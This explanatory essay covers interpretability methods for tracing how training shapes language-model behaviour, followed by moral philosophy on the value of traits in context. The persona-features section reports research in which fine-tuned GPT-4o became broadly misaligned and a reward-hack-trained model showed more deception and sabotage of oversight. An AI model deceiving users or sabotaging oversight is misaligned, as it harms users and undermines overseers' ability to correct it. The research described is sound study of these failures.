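For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons called MLPs transform the information at each position. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, many behaviours arise from circuits, which are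 groups of components that work together across layers.

### Patching, ablation and mediation

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a network with its value from another run. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measured the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, a small open model, the difference averaged +3.790.

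They then ran a second prompt in which Alice, not John, gave the drink, and recorded the residual stream at "Alice" in three layers. They ran the original prompt again, replaced the values at the second "John" with these, and let the network compute the rest. The average difference fell to −0.333, so the preference for "Mary" depended on the values at that position. But random values of the same overall size lowered it to −0.336. The patch worked by destroying information about John, and it didn't matter that the new values came from Alice.

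Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head with an average, and the difference fell by 2.66. The model still preferred the correct name in 78% of prompts, so the head contributed a lot to the preference but was not its only cause.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Let $x$ be 0 or 1 for two versions of a prompt, $M(x)$ the value that the component takes for that version, and $Y(x,m)$ the output when a researcher sets the component to $m$. Then

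$$\text{total effect}=Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(0)),$$
$$\text{direct effect}=Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0)),$$
$$\text{indirect effect}=Y(0,M(1))-Y(0,M(0)).$$

Suppose a model's score for praising a poem is 0.7 if a stranger wrote it and 2.1 if the user did. If we patch one component's value from the user's version into the stranger's, the score rises to 1.7. If we patch it the other way, the score for the user's poem falls to 1.1. The total effect of authorship is 1.4, and 1.0 of that passes through the component.

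The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. If the two patched scores were 1.2 and 0.8, the indirect effect would be 0.5 and the direct effect 0.1. The remaining 0.8 would be an interaction, calculated in the same way as for two objectives. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain such interactions, which grow with the distance between the original and patched values.

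In these formulas, $x$ can represent training instead of a prompt, with 0 for training without an objective and 1 for training with it. If $Y$ is the rate of a behaviour, the indirect effect is the increase in that rate when researchers copy one internal representation from the model trained with the objective into the model trained without it. This makes the claim about mechanism precise, but measuring the effect still requires the counterfactual training run.

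### The links between objective and behaviour

Patching within a finished model varies the prompt but not the training. It can show which component produces a behaviour now, but that component may have come from any stage of training. Suppose researchers found a feature for whimsical creatures in GPT-5.4 and showed that ablating it stopped the model from mentioning goblins. They would not yet have shown that the Nerdy reward strengthened the feature, because any model trained on enough fairy tales might have one like it.

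A complete explanation runs from the objective to a change in the weights, from there to an internal representation, and from the representation to the behaviour. Each link needs its own intervention:

| Link | Intervention | For the goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Objective to weights | Train with and without the objective, using several seeds | Repeat the reinforcement learning without the Nerdy reward |
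| Weights to representation | Transplant or undo the weight change and record the internal values | Put the changed weights into the earlier checkpoint and see whether the creature feature becomes more active |
| Representation to behaviour | Patch, ablate or steer the representation | Return the feature to its earlier level and count the goblins |

Evidence for each link separately may not show how much of the behaviour the whole chain explains. The reward could strengthen the creature feature slightly but produce most of the goblins through something else, such as a general preference for metaphors. The last intervention should therefore undo the change training made to the feature, instead of pushing the feature as far as possible.

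### Comparing a model before and after a stage

Researchers can patch between two checkpoints by giving both the same prompt and copying activations from one into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method to find out why fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B were better at keeping track of things mentioned in a text. Copying the output of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the original was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned model's performance. Both models used the same basic mechanism, so fine-tuning had mainly strengthened what the model learned in pretraining.

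Patching can also rule out a proposed mechanism. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's values for a set of periodic features into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying values along a few directions where the models differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The change was therefore concentrated in a small part of the representation, but locating it does not explain what the directions mean.

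Sometimes training changes how a model uses a representation more than the representation itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared OLMo 2 before and after supervised fine-tuning on textbook summaries. The study's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after fine-tuning. Copying the fine-tuned model's internal values for the summary into the base model did not transfer this difference at any layer, but copying its values for the tokens after the summary did from layer 12 onwards.

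A network that is part base model and part fine-tuned model can also behave like neither. In another comparison in the same paper, copying values from the fine-tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. One control is to measure how much crossing between models disrupts the network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patched in values from arithmetic problems with a different carried digit, then subtracted the effect of patching between the same checkpoints on the same problem. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) attached the same late layers to the early layers of the base model and to those of its post-trained descendant, to see whether the late change depended on the early one.

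Patching requires a guess about where to look, whereas a crosscoder searches for differences. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each list of internal values as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It gives feature $i$ a shared strength $z_i$ and a separate direction in each model, so the reconstructed values are

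$$\hat x^{\text{base}}=\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat x^{\text{tuned}}=\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{\text{tuned}}.$$

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{tuned}}\|}.$$

An $R_i$ near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and an $R_i$ near 1 indicates a feature found only in the base model. If the lengths are 0.02 in the base model and 0.98 in the fine-tuned model, $R_i$ is 0.02 and the feature appears to be new in the fine-tuned model.

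But a feature that a crosscoder labels as exclusive to the fine-tuned model may not be new. Many crosscoders penalise the use of features, which can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model even though the base model represents it weakly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that most of the features that such a crosscoder labelled as exclusive to a chat model had problems of this kind. One remedy is to drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes another, which reserves 10% of the dictionary for features with identical directions in both models and leaves the rest free to capture differences.

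Even a feature that is truly new shows only that the training stage changed the model. To attribute the feature to the objective, researchers would need to run the same comparison on a copy of the model that had gone through a neutral stage.

### Subtracting a stage's weight change

A training stage changes the weights by $\Delta=\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}$. One can try to remove the stage's effect without retraining by subtracting $\Delta$ from the deployed model's weights. If the stage came last, this just restores the earlier checkpoint. If other stages followed, the result can differ from the model that training without that stage would have produced.

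Subtracting one training stage's weight changes from the final model assumes that the later stages would have made the same changes without it. For example, a weight might be 0.35 after pretraining, 0.28 after fine-tuning and 0.31 after reinforcement learning. Subtracting fine-tuning's change of −0.07 from the final value gives 0.38. But without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning would have started from 0.35 with different rollouts, and might have lowered the weight to 0.33.

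*Weight Patching* (2026) replaces the weights of individual components in a base model with those from a specialised version. It suggests that components that stand out under activation patching may gather and pass on information, while the weights that first produced a change may be elsewhere.

The absence of a behaviour is also weak evidence about what is in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a behavioural change into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The behaviour sometimes largely reverted, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the original edit on average and never more than 2%. It had counteracted the edit through other changes to the weights.

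### Persona features in GPT-4o

The most detailed attempt to trace how training changes a model's features, and through them its behaviour, concerns emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong answers in one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not.

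The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, built from GPT-4o's internal values on pretraining text. They measured how much each feature's average activity rose on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest rises across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the internal values while the model wrote. Ten features produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

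The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

This is good evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, and comparison with the models trained on correct answers links the feature's rise to the incorrect content. It does not show how much of the misalignment passed through the feature. The researchers chose the strongest steering that kept answers coherent, and subtracting that much may push the feature below its level in the original GPT-4o. To measure the indirect effect, they could hold the feature at its original level in a fine-tuned model and see how much misalignment remained.

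A single feature cannot explain all the misaligned behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched any one feature.

The toxic persona feature doesn't show which training data raised it either, because insecure code and all eight kinds of wrong answers did so. The pattern across several features is more informative. Obviously wrong advice raised features for sarcasm, whereas subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. However, the comparison linking a sarcasm feature to absurd answers used only one seed per dataset.

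The feature's level rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The persona may change answers only above some threshold, or the test's 44 prompts may be too few to reveal a small change. The feature's level also rose in GPT-4o after training on reward hacks. That model scored 0% on the main test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

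Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a model could grade it automatically, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. After a long and varied post-training process, the misaligned persona might not be among the largest changes.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, an Anthropic study introduced persona vectors, which represent a trait such as evil or sycophancy as one direction without requiring a dictionary of features. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), who adapt the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, take 20 questions and five ways of telling the model to show a trait. They do the same with instructions to show the opposite. After a judge removes answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction, they average the internal values for each group and subtract:

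$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}.$$

Anthropic's study also used these vectors to predict which training data would make a model adopt a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give its formula for a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as

$$I(x,y)=v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $y'$ is the model's own answer to the prompt and $a$ is the internal values for an answer. If the training answer scores 4.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 1.5, the difference of 2.5 suggests that training on the example will make the model more evil. If the model's own answer already scores 4.0, the example should teach it little about the trait. Researchers can calculate this before any fine-tuning, but only training can confirm the forecast.

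Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of these vectors in 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Adding the early vectors to the finished chatbot increased the corresponding trait, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 would mean identical directions). Results for another open model, Apertus-8B, were qualitatively similar.

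This suggests that pretraining already supplies the direction for an evil persona, and that later objectives change how readily the model expresses it. The behaviour may then need both pretraining and the later objectives, which would be another case of joint necessity.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also conclude that DPO was mainly responsible for suppressing evil and sycophancy, because steering towards those traits had less effect after DPO. For sycophancy, this conflicts with the finding by Blank and colleagues that DPO made Olmo 3 abandon correct answers more often, though the two studies tested different kinds of sycophancy. A smaller steering effect also does not prove that training suppressed the trait, because the effect is the steered score minus the unsteered one, and the score of a model that was already more sycophantic would have less room to rise.

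### From training data to internal concepts

Several methods published in 2026 combine data attribution with these internal measurements. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) calculate an influence function for a single component, using only its weights and a test of what it does. They applied it to induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In four small Pythia models, removing high-influence samples, at most 10% of the training samples, delayed the formation of these heads, and repeating such samples sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML.

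However, the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples. The samples affected when the heads formed, but other data were enough to produce the heads. It would therefore be wrong to say that the samples created the heads, even though deleting the samples had a real effect.

Kowal and colleagues instead replace the behaviour measure in the influence function with the strength of a concept, such as the evil persona vector. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, removed the examples each method ranked highest, and retrained. Their method reduced the evil score more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, and training on the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples gave a score about ten times as high.

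The calculation took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time spent approximating the Hessian. Anthropic's formula took 142 seconds. An even simpler method, which scores only the training answer, took 57 seconds but sometimes failed completely on mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes, which do not look evil. The faster methods measure how closely data resemble a concept, but data can cause harm without resembling it.

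Retraining tests the whole path from data to behaviour, but it does not show that the effect passed through the persona vector, because the same examples could have changed the behaviour by another route. Kowal and colleagues would need to retrain on the bad examples while holding the vector's strength constant to find out whether the effect depends on the vector.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for side effects of single training examples. They approximated a 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusals with a weighted sum of 75 features, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the sum's weights. In these estimates, training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also linked requests to describe religious or ethnic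 groups more strongly with refusal, and requests for copyright permission more strongly with compliance.

These are changes to the approximation, which captures only part of what the model does. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Retraining without examples that human reviewers had flagged with the method's help raised accuracy on 200 prompts from 79.5% to 84.0%. But the experiment used only one seed and didn't test removing random examples, and the original model had scored 85.0%.

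### When other components compensate

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed an attention layer from Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer's effect increased. This leaves it unclear whether to attribute the behaviour to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the ones that compensate when it is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across ordinary pretraining text, but it was incomplete and noisy.

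In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components do not switch on in response to the damage. They reduced an important signal in steps, with $\lambda=1$ for the intact network, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. Over this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

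Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3. In the intact network the component contributes −2, so it works against the answer. With the signal removed it contributes +1, so an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that compensates for the missing signal. Across four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three levels of the signal also predicted the components' contributions at other levels fairly well.

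If this holds for other tasks, researchers can measure compensation and allow for it by reducing a signal gradually. Gradual reduction would not solve the similar problem of overdetermination in training, where, for example, induction heads formed even without their most influential samples.

### Internal values that never occur in use

Patching can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Copying the second coordinate of the second state into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle because $0.9^2+0.9^2=1.62>1$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching coordinates in a setting like this will produce abnormal states if researchers do it often enough,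 and finds that such states are common in practice.

Later layers may respond to such a state in ways unrelated to normal behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a dispute over one case. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant, and Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens.

An abnormal state is harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, therefore measures both how far a patched value lies from normal ones and how much it changes the output. It flags values more than two units from the average, with units scaled to how much normal values vary. By default, it treats an abnormal value as a problem only if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect under study. The distance threshold must be chosen carefully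 because distances grow with the number of dimensions. With 100 independent dimensions, even a typical value would be about 10 units from the average.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Several mechanisms may explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a more general result by Sutter and colleagues, that a sufficiently flexible way of matching networks to algorithms can match any network to any algorithm.

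Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. For claims about training, comparing checkpoints can be one of these tests. If two circuits explain the goblins equally well but only one changed during reinforcement learning, the unchanged circuit cannot alone explain the rise. The behaviour may still require that circuit, so the comparison narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it.

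Steering results are also ambiguous because traits overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for nervousness and carelessness point in partly similar directions. If two such vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one would also add 2 units along the other, and a researcher might attribute mistakes to nervousness when carelessness caused them. Testing several traits after each intervention would reveal such side effects.

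Fine-tuning may also produce a behaviour in a way that steering cannot reproduce. A network block typically outputs $x+F(x)$, its input plus a correction. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning the block changes only $F(x)$, whereas steering after the block acts on the whole sum. A steering vector that makes a model flatter users therefore shows one possible cause of flattery, which may differ from the change that training made. The two sometimes match closely. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues in which adding a vector to a single layer reproduced most of one fine-tuning effect.

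### A temporary circuit in early training

Examining a finished network can also miss the mechanisms that shaped it. Dahiya and Blondin followed the Mary-and-John task through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion weights. For a period early in training, all three gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. After 2,000 steps, the smallest model chose the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its general next-word prediction was still improving. The same dip appeared in nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

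At this stage, replacing the values at the second "John" with those for "Alice" had the opposite effect from in the finished model. It raised the average difference between the correct and repeated names from −0.753 to +0.200, so information that the finished model depends on was pushing the early model towards the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a group of attention heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the difference by 0.804.

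At step 2,000, the attention head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive. It directed less than 1% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John", compared with 93% in the finished model. When the researchers transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, the difference rose to +0.849, closing 35% of the gap with the finished model. In the two larger models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

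Someone who studied only the finished model would find a head that suppresses the repeated name but no sign of the period when copying dominated, and might conclude that training had simply built the head up to solve the task. The objective was next-word prediction throughout, so a change of mechanism between two checkpoints is not evidence that the objective changed.

Researchers can recover this history if they have enough saved checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin did so, but could not explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once the model has started copying, or the order may come from the training data. They suggest testing these explanations by changing the data or interfering with copying during training, then measuring the effect on suppression.

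## Judging a trait when the rest of the model has changed

Even a complete causal history of a trait does not show whether the trait is good or bad. Researchers might trace a chatbot's bluntness from a reward signal, through a change in the weights, to the replies users see, but a developer would still have to decide whether to keep the bluntness. That decision is harder if further training has changed the rest of the model since anyone last judged the trait.

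Suppose a chatbot is blunt, and its replies depend on what would help its users. When someone asks about a business plan with a fatal flaw, it names the flaw in its first sentence, and the person keeps their savings. The developer finds that users benefit from this bluntness and records it as a good trait. After further training, the chatbot is still blunt, but its replies no longer depend on what would help users. When a mourner asks for a quick look at a eulogy an hour before the funeral, the new model calls it dull and badly organised. Whether the developer's verdict still holds depends on how the value of a part relates to the value of the whole, which philosophers have debated for more than a century.

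### Value in isolation and value in a whole

The philosopher G. E. Moore distinguished things that are good as a means, because of their effects, from things that are good in themselves, or have intrinsic value. To judge intrinsic value, he used what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) calls the method of isolation, which is to imagine a universe containing only the thing in question and ask whether that universe would be good. This prevents the thing's relations to everything else from influencing the verdict.

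Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, argued that we can't find the value of a complicated thing by judging each part in this way and adding up the results. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. This awareness has great value, but the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness can't supply the rest of the value, because awareness of other things is often worth very little. Moore called such a whole organic, meaning only that its value differs from the sum of its parts' values.

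He also insisted that a part has exactly the same intrinsic value inside a whole as outside it. He compared inferring that each part of a valuable whole must be valuable to inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are two. The extra value belongs to the whole, so if two parts have values $a$ and $b$, and their combination has a further value $c$, the total is $a+b+c$.

Moore applied this to punishment. He thought that vice and pain are both bad, but that a vicious person's pain can improve the situation because the combination is good. Suppose vice is worth −10, pain is worth −4, and their combination adds 6. The total is −8, which is better than the −10 of unpunished vice, even though the pain itself is still worth −4.

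Bluntness is hard to judge in isolation, the way Moore judged a beautiful world with nobody in it, because we can't imagine bluntness without something blunt that has other dispositions too. A chatbot's bluntness may also be good only as a means, and Moore accepted that the value of a means varies with the circumstances. In that case, we don't need his principle of organic unities to explain the business plan and the eulogy, because the same style has good effects in one conversation and bad effects in the other. The principle matters to someone who thinks that frank advice given out of concern for a person is good beyond its effects. Either way, the developer can't work out the value of the new model from a fixed value for bluntness.

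### From one pair of cases to all of them

A more practical approach is to compare two cases that differ in a single factor. The philosopher James Rachels did this in 1975 to challenge the view that active euthanasia is worse than passive euthanasia because killing is worse than letting die. In one case, Smith sets out to drown his young cousin and does so. In the other, Jones sets out to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Rachels invites us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that if typical killings are worse, it must be because of other factors.

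Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the move from this pair to killing in general. His argument has four steps:

1. A contrast argument changes one factor, holds everything else fixed, and asks whether the two cases differ morally.
2. To reach a general conclusion from one pair, it must assume that a factor which matters anywhere makes a difference in every such pair. Otherwise killing could be worse than letting die in other cases, even if it is not worse in this one.
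3. This assumption rests on another, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from its factors. If killing always adds the same amount of wrongness, replacing letting die with killing always changes the total.
4. It is doubtful that moral status is such a sum, so one pair cannot support the general conclusion.

One reason for doubt is that factors might combine in some other way, such as by multiplying. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the strength of the victim's claim not to be harmed, multiplied by 2 for killing and by 1 for letting die. If an innocent person's claim has a strength of 10, killing them scores 20 and letting them die scores 10. If a murderous attacker has lost the claim altogether, both acts score 0. Someone who compared only cases with attackers would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that killing is never worse than letting die.

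In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill refers to pairs of his own in which killing seems worse than letting die, which suggests the opposite of what Rachels concluded. He argues that at least one of the conflicting intuitions must be mistaken, so philosophers need to explain how people came to have it. That follows if killing is worse either in every such pair or in none. Kagan questions that assumption, and if he is right to, both intuitions could be correct about their own cases.

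Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, turns the doubt about addition into a proof. In the additive model of reasons, each relevant factor $x_i$ equals 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and has a fixed weight $w_i$. One version of the model implies that we ought to act exactly when

$$\sum_i w_i x_i>0.$$

Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain can make heat more bearable. Suppose someone should run when it is both hot and rainy, or neither, but not when it is only one. Running in hot rain requires $w_1+w_2>0$, and running when it is cool and dry requires $-w_1-w_2>0$. Adding these gives $0>0$, so no weights can produce this pattern.

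Defenders of the model can reply that discomfort is the real reason not to run, and that heat and rain matter only through their effect on it. Keeling accepts that this reply may work, but offers a harder case. Some acts are right only if two reasons are both present, while for others either reason is enough. When one reason is present and the other absent, the sum is $w_1-w_2$ or $w_2-w_1$. The model can treat these two situations alike only if the weights are equal, which makes both sums zero. It can then represent "either reason is enough" if a sum of zero justifies acting, or "both are necessary" if it does not, but it cannot represent both kinds of act. An additivist might add a background reason for or against acting that is present in every situation, so that the sums can differ between the two kinds of act. Keeling argues that no plausible modification avoids the dilemma, but the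 dilemma is much less damaging if such background reasons are allowed.

Kagan's objection holds even if adding up the contributions of separate traits sometimes works. The developer compared blunt and gentle versions of an attentive model and learned that bluntness benefits users in that model. Recording bluntness as good in general assumes that it makes the same contribution in every model. A comparison that found no benefit would be just as limited, since bluntness could still matter a great deal in a different model.

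### Considerations that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan's objection requires. He holds that something that favours an act in one situation may have no force in another, or may even count against it, a view called holism about reasons (PhilPapers, *moral particularism*). In one of his examples, a boy squashes worms for fun. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but Dancy thinks the boy's pleasure counts against what he is doing. Donnan (2008) sets out the opposing view, atomism, on which a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason on the same side in every other.

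This differs from saying that other considerations outweigh the pleasure. The earlier philosopher W. D. Ross thought that certain considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in favour of an act, even when stronger ones oppose it. If bluntness worked like this, it would add something good to the reply about the eulogy, but the hurt it caused would outweigh that good. A gentler reply would then be better overall but would still lose something of value, and it is hard to say what the mourner would lose. If the mourner would lose nothing, Dancy's view fits the case better, because the bluntness is part of what is wrong with the reply.

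Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, applies the same idea to intrinsic value. He agrees with Moore that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts have elsewhere, but he thinks the parts' own values change with the context. Roughly, if a thing's value depends on the reasons it gives us, and those reasons vary, its value varies too. Moore would say that bluntness has the same intrinsic value in both chatbots, and that the badness lies in its combination with indifference. Dancy could say that the bluntness itself has become bad.

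The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two accounts can always give the same total, because we can assign the extra value $c$ either to the whole or to one of the parts. They can still differ in how well they explain that total. If deserved pain became purely good, as Dancy's approach suggests, the right response to it would be simple joy. A mixture of satisfaction and sorrow seems more fitting, which favours Moore. But the developer only needs to know which model is better, and the answer is the same wherever the extra value lies.

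Some considerations may count for an action in one context and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, calls this view weak particularism and points out that its defenders have to explain why some reasons vary with context and others do not, since they cannot rely on the claim that all reasons vary. Deceiving users in order to harm them plausibly counts against a reply whatever else the model does, but this claim needs its own argument. The value of bluntness varies with context, but this does not show that the value of every trait does.

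### Ways to keep addition

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity by describing the parts differently. Kant is usually taken to hold that happiness makes things better in a virtuous person and worse in a vicious one, so happiness seems to have no fixed value to add. Schwarz replies that the good thing is people getting what they deserve. A happy virtuous person has what she deserves and a happy vicious person does not, so the values add up once we count desert among the things that matter. He treats additivity more as a constraint on how we describe value than as a discovery about it, so he thinks that when the values don't add up, we should revise our list of what ultimately matters.

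Similarly, the developer could replace "bluntness" with "the user learns something useful" and "the user suffers pointless hurt". The reply about the business plan does well on usefulness, and the reply about the eulogy does badly on hurt. These descriptions may well have stable values that can be added up. But the developer would have to measure usefulness and hurt directly, because they can't be inferred from a measurement of bluntness.

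Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity rules out much less than people suppose. He begins with a simple version, in which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. This version collapses immediately. "X and X" is just X, so the value of X would be twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. Brown's corrected version is

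$$v(X\text{ and }Y)=v(X)+v(\text{not-}X\text{ or }Y),$$

where the two statements on the right have no content in common.

The corrected version fits even values that seem to interact. The table below applies the numbers from Brown's example of virtue and happiness to the two traits of a chatbot:

| | Blunt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to users' interests | 6 | 4 |
| Does not attend to them | 0 | 2 |

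Bluntness adds 2 points in the attentive model and subtracts 2 in the other. Even so, following Brown's method, we can find parts whose values add up correctly. Each part is a statement that rules out one of the four models:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| The model is not both attentive and blunt | −2 |
| The model is not both attentive and gentle | 0 |
| The model is not both inattentive and gentle | 2 |
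| The model is not both inattentive and blunt | 4 |

The attentive, blunt model satisfies every statement except the one that rules it out, and its sum is $0+2+4=6$. The inattentive, blunt model's sum is $-2+0+2=0$. The method also gives the right values for the other two models, and it works for any starting values.

Additivity in this sense is compatible with Kagan's doubts, because none of these parts is bluntness. Brown found the parts by working backwards from the values of the wholes, and he accepts that parts found this way don't explain those values. He concludes that additivity matters only when the parts are "complete", meaning they can exist by themselves. A quarter cut from a painting is complete, because it can hang on a wall by itself. Redness is incomplete, because nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. Bluntness is incomplete too, since every blunt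 model has other dispositions. For incomplete parts, Brown argues, only the values of the wholes matter in practice.

Brown also discusses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's stricter view that highly indeterminate states have no value, not even a value of zero. "The model is blunt" would be such a state because it leaves open whether the model is worth 6 or 0. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* uses the same idea to question some philosophers' claim that pleasure at another person's misfortune is an organic unity. For the chatbots, denying that bluntness has a value of its own is less misleading than averaging its effects. Averaging +2 and −2 gives zero, which would suggest that bluntness makes no difference when it makes a substantial difference in both models.

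### Whether it is the same trait

The two chatbots may have different traits with the same name, rather than one shared trait whose value is in dispute. Moore observed that we still call an arm an arm after it has been cut off, although a dead arm has only some of a living arm's properties. Similarly, the two chatbots may phrase criticism the same way, while only one of them does so because it would help.

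A behavioural test counts the trait as the same if both models are blunt equally often on the same prompts. If each gives a blunt reply to 80% of requests for feedback on plans and drafts, they share the trait on that test. But if the developer adds prompts from people who no longer have time to change anything, the attentive model's rate might fall to 10% on those prompts while the other's stays at 80%. Whether the models share the trait therefore depends on which prompts the developer includes.

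If we judge by internal mechanism, the trait is the same when the same process in the network produces it. Researchers could find a direction for bluntness in the attentive model's activations, then check whether subtracting that direction makes the retrained model gentle. The further training may have changed only when this direction becomes active. The same direction would then produce bluntness in both models, but examining the earlier layers would show that different things activate it in each.

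A third test is whether both models are blunt for the same reasons. "Reasons" here means the facts in the prompt that affect what a model does, and implies nothing about how it deliberates. Researchers could tell each model in some prompts that the user has a week to revise a draft, and in others that no time is left. If this changes how blunt one model is but not the other, they are blunt for different reasons. A model's own explanation of its bluntness is weaker evidence, because it could mention the user's interests even if they don't affect how blunt it is.

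The three tests can disagree, as these invented changes to the attentive, blunt model show:

| Change | Same behaviour on the original test? | Same mechanism? | Same reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training removes its attention to users' interests | Yes | Yes, if we look only at the bluntness direction | No |
| A different network learns to match its replies to every prompt | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
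| A new system prompt says that users cannot revise their drafts | No | Yes | Yes |

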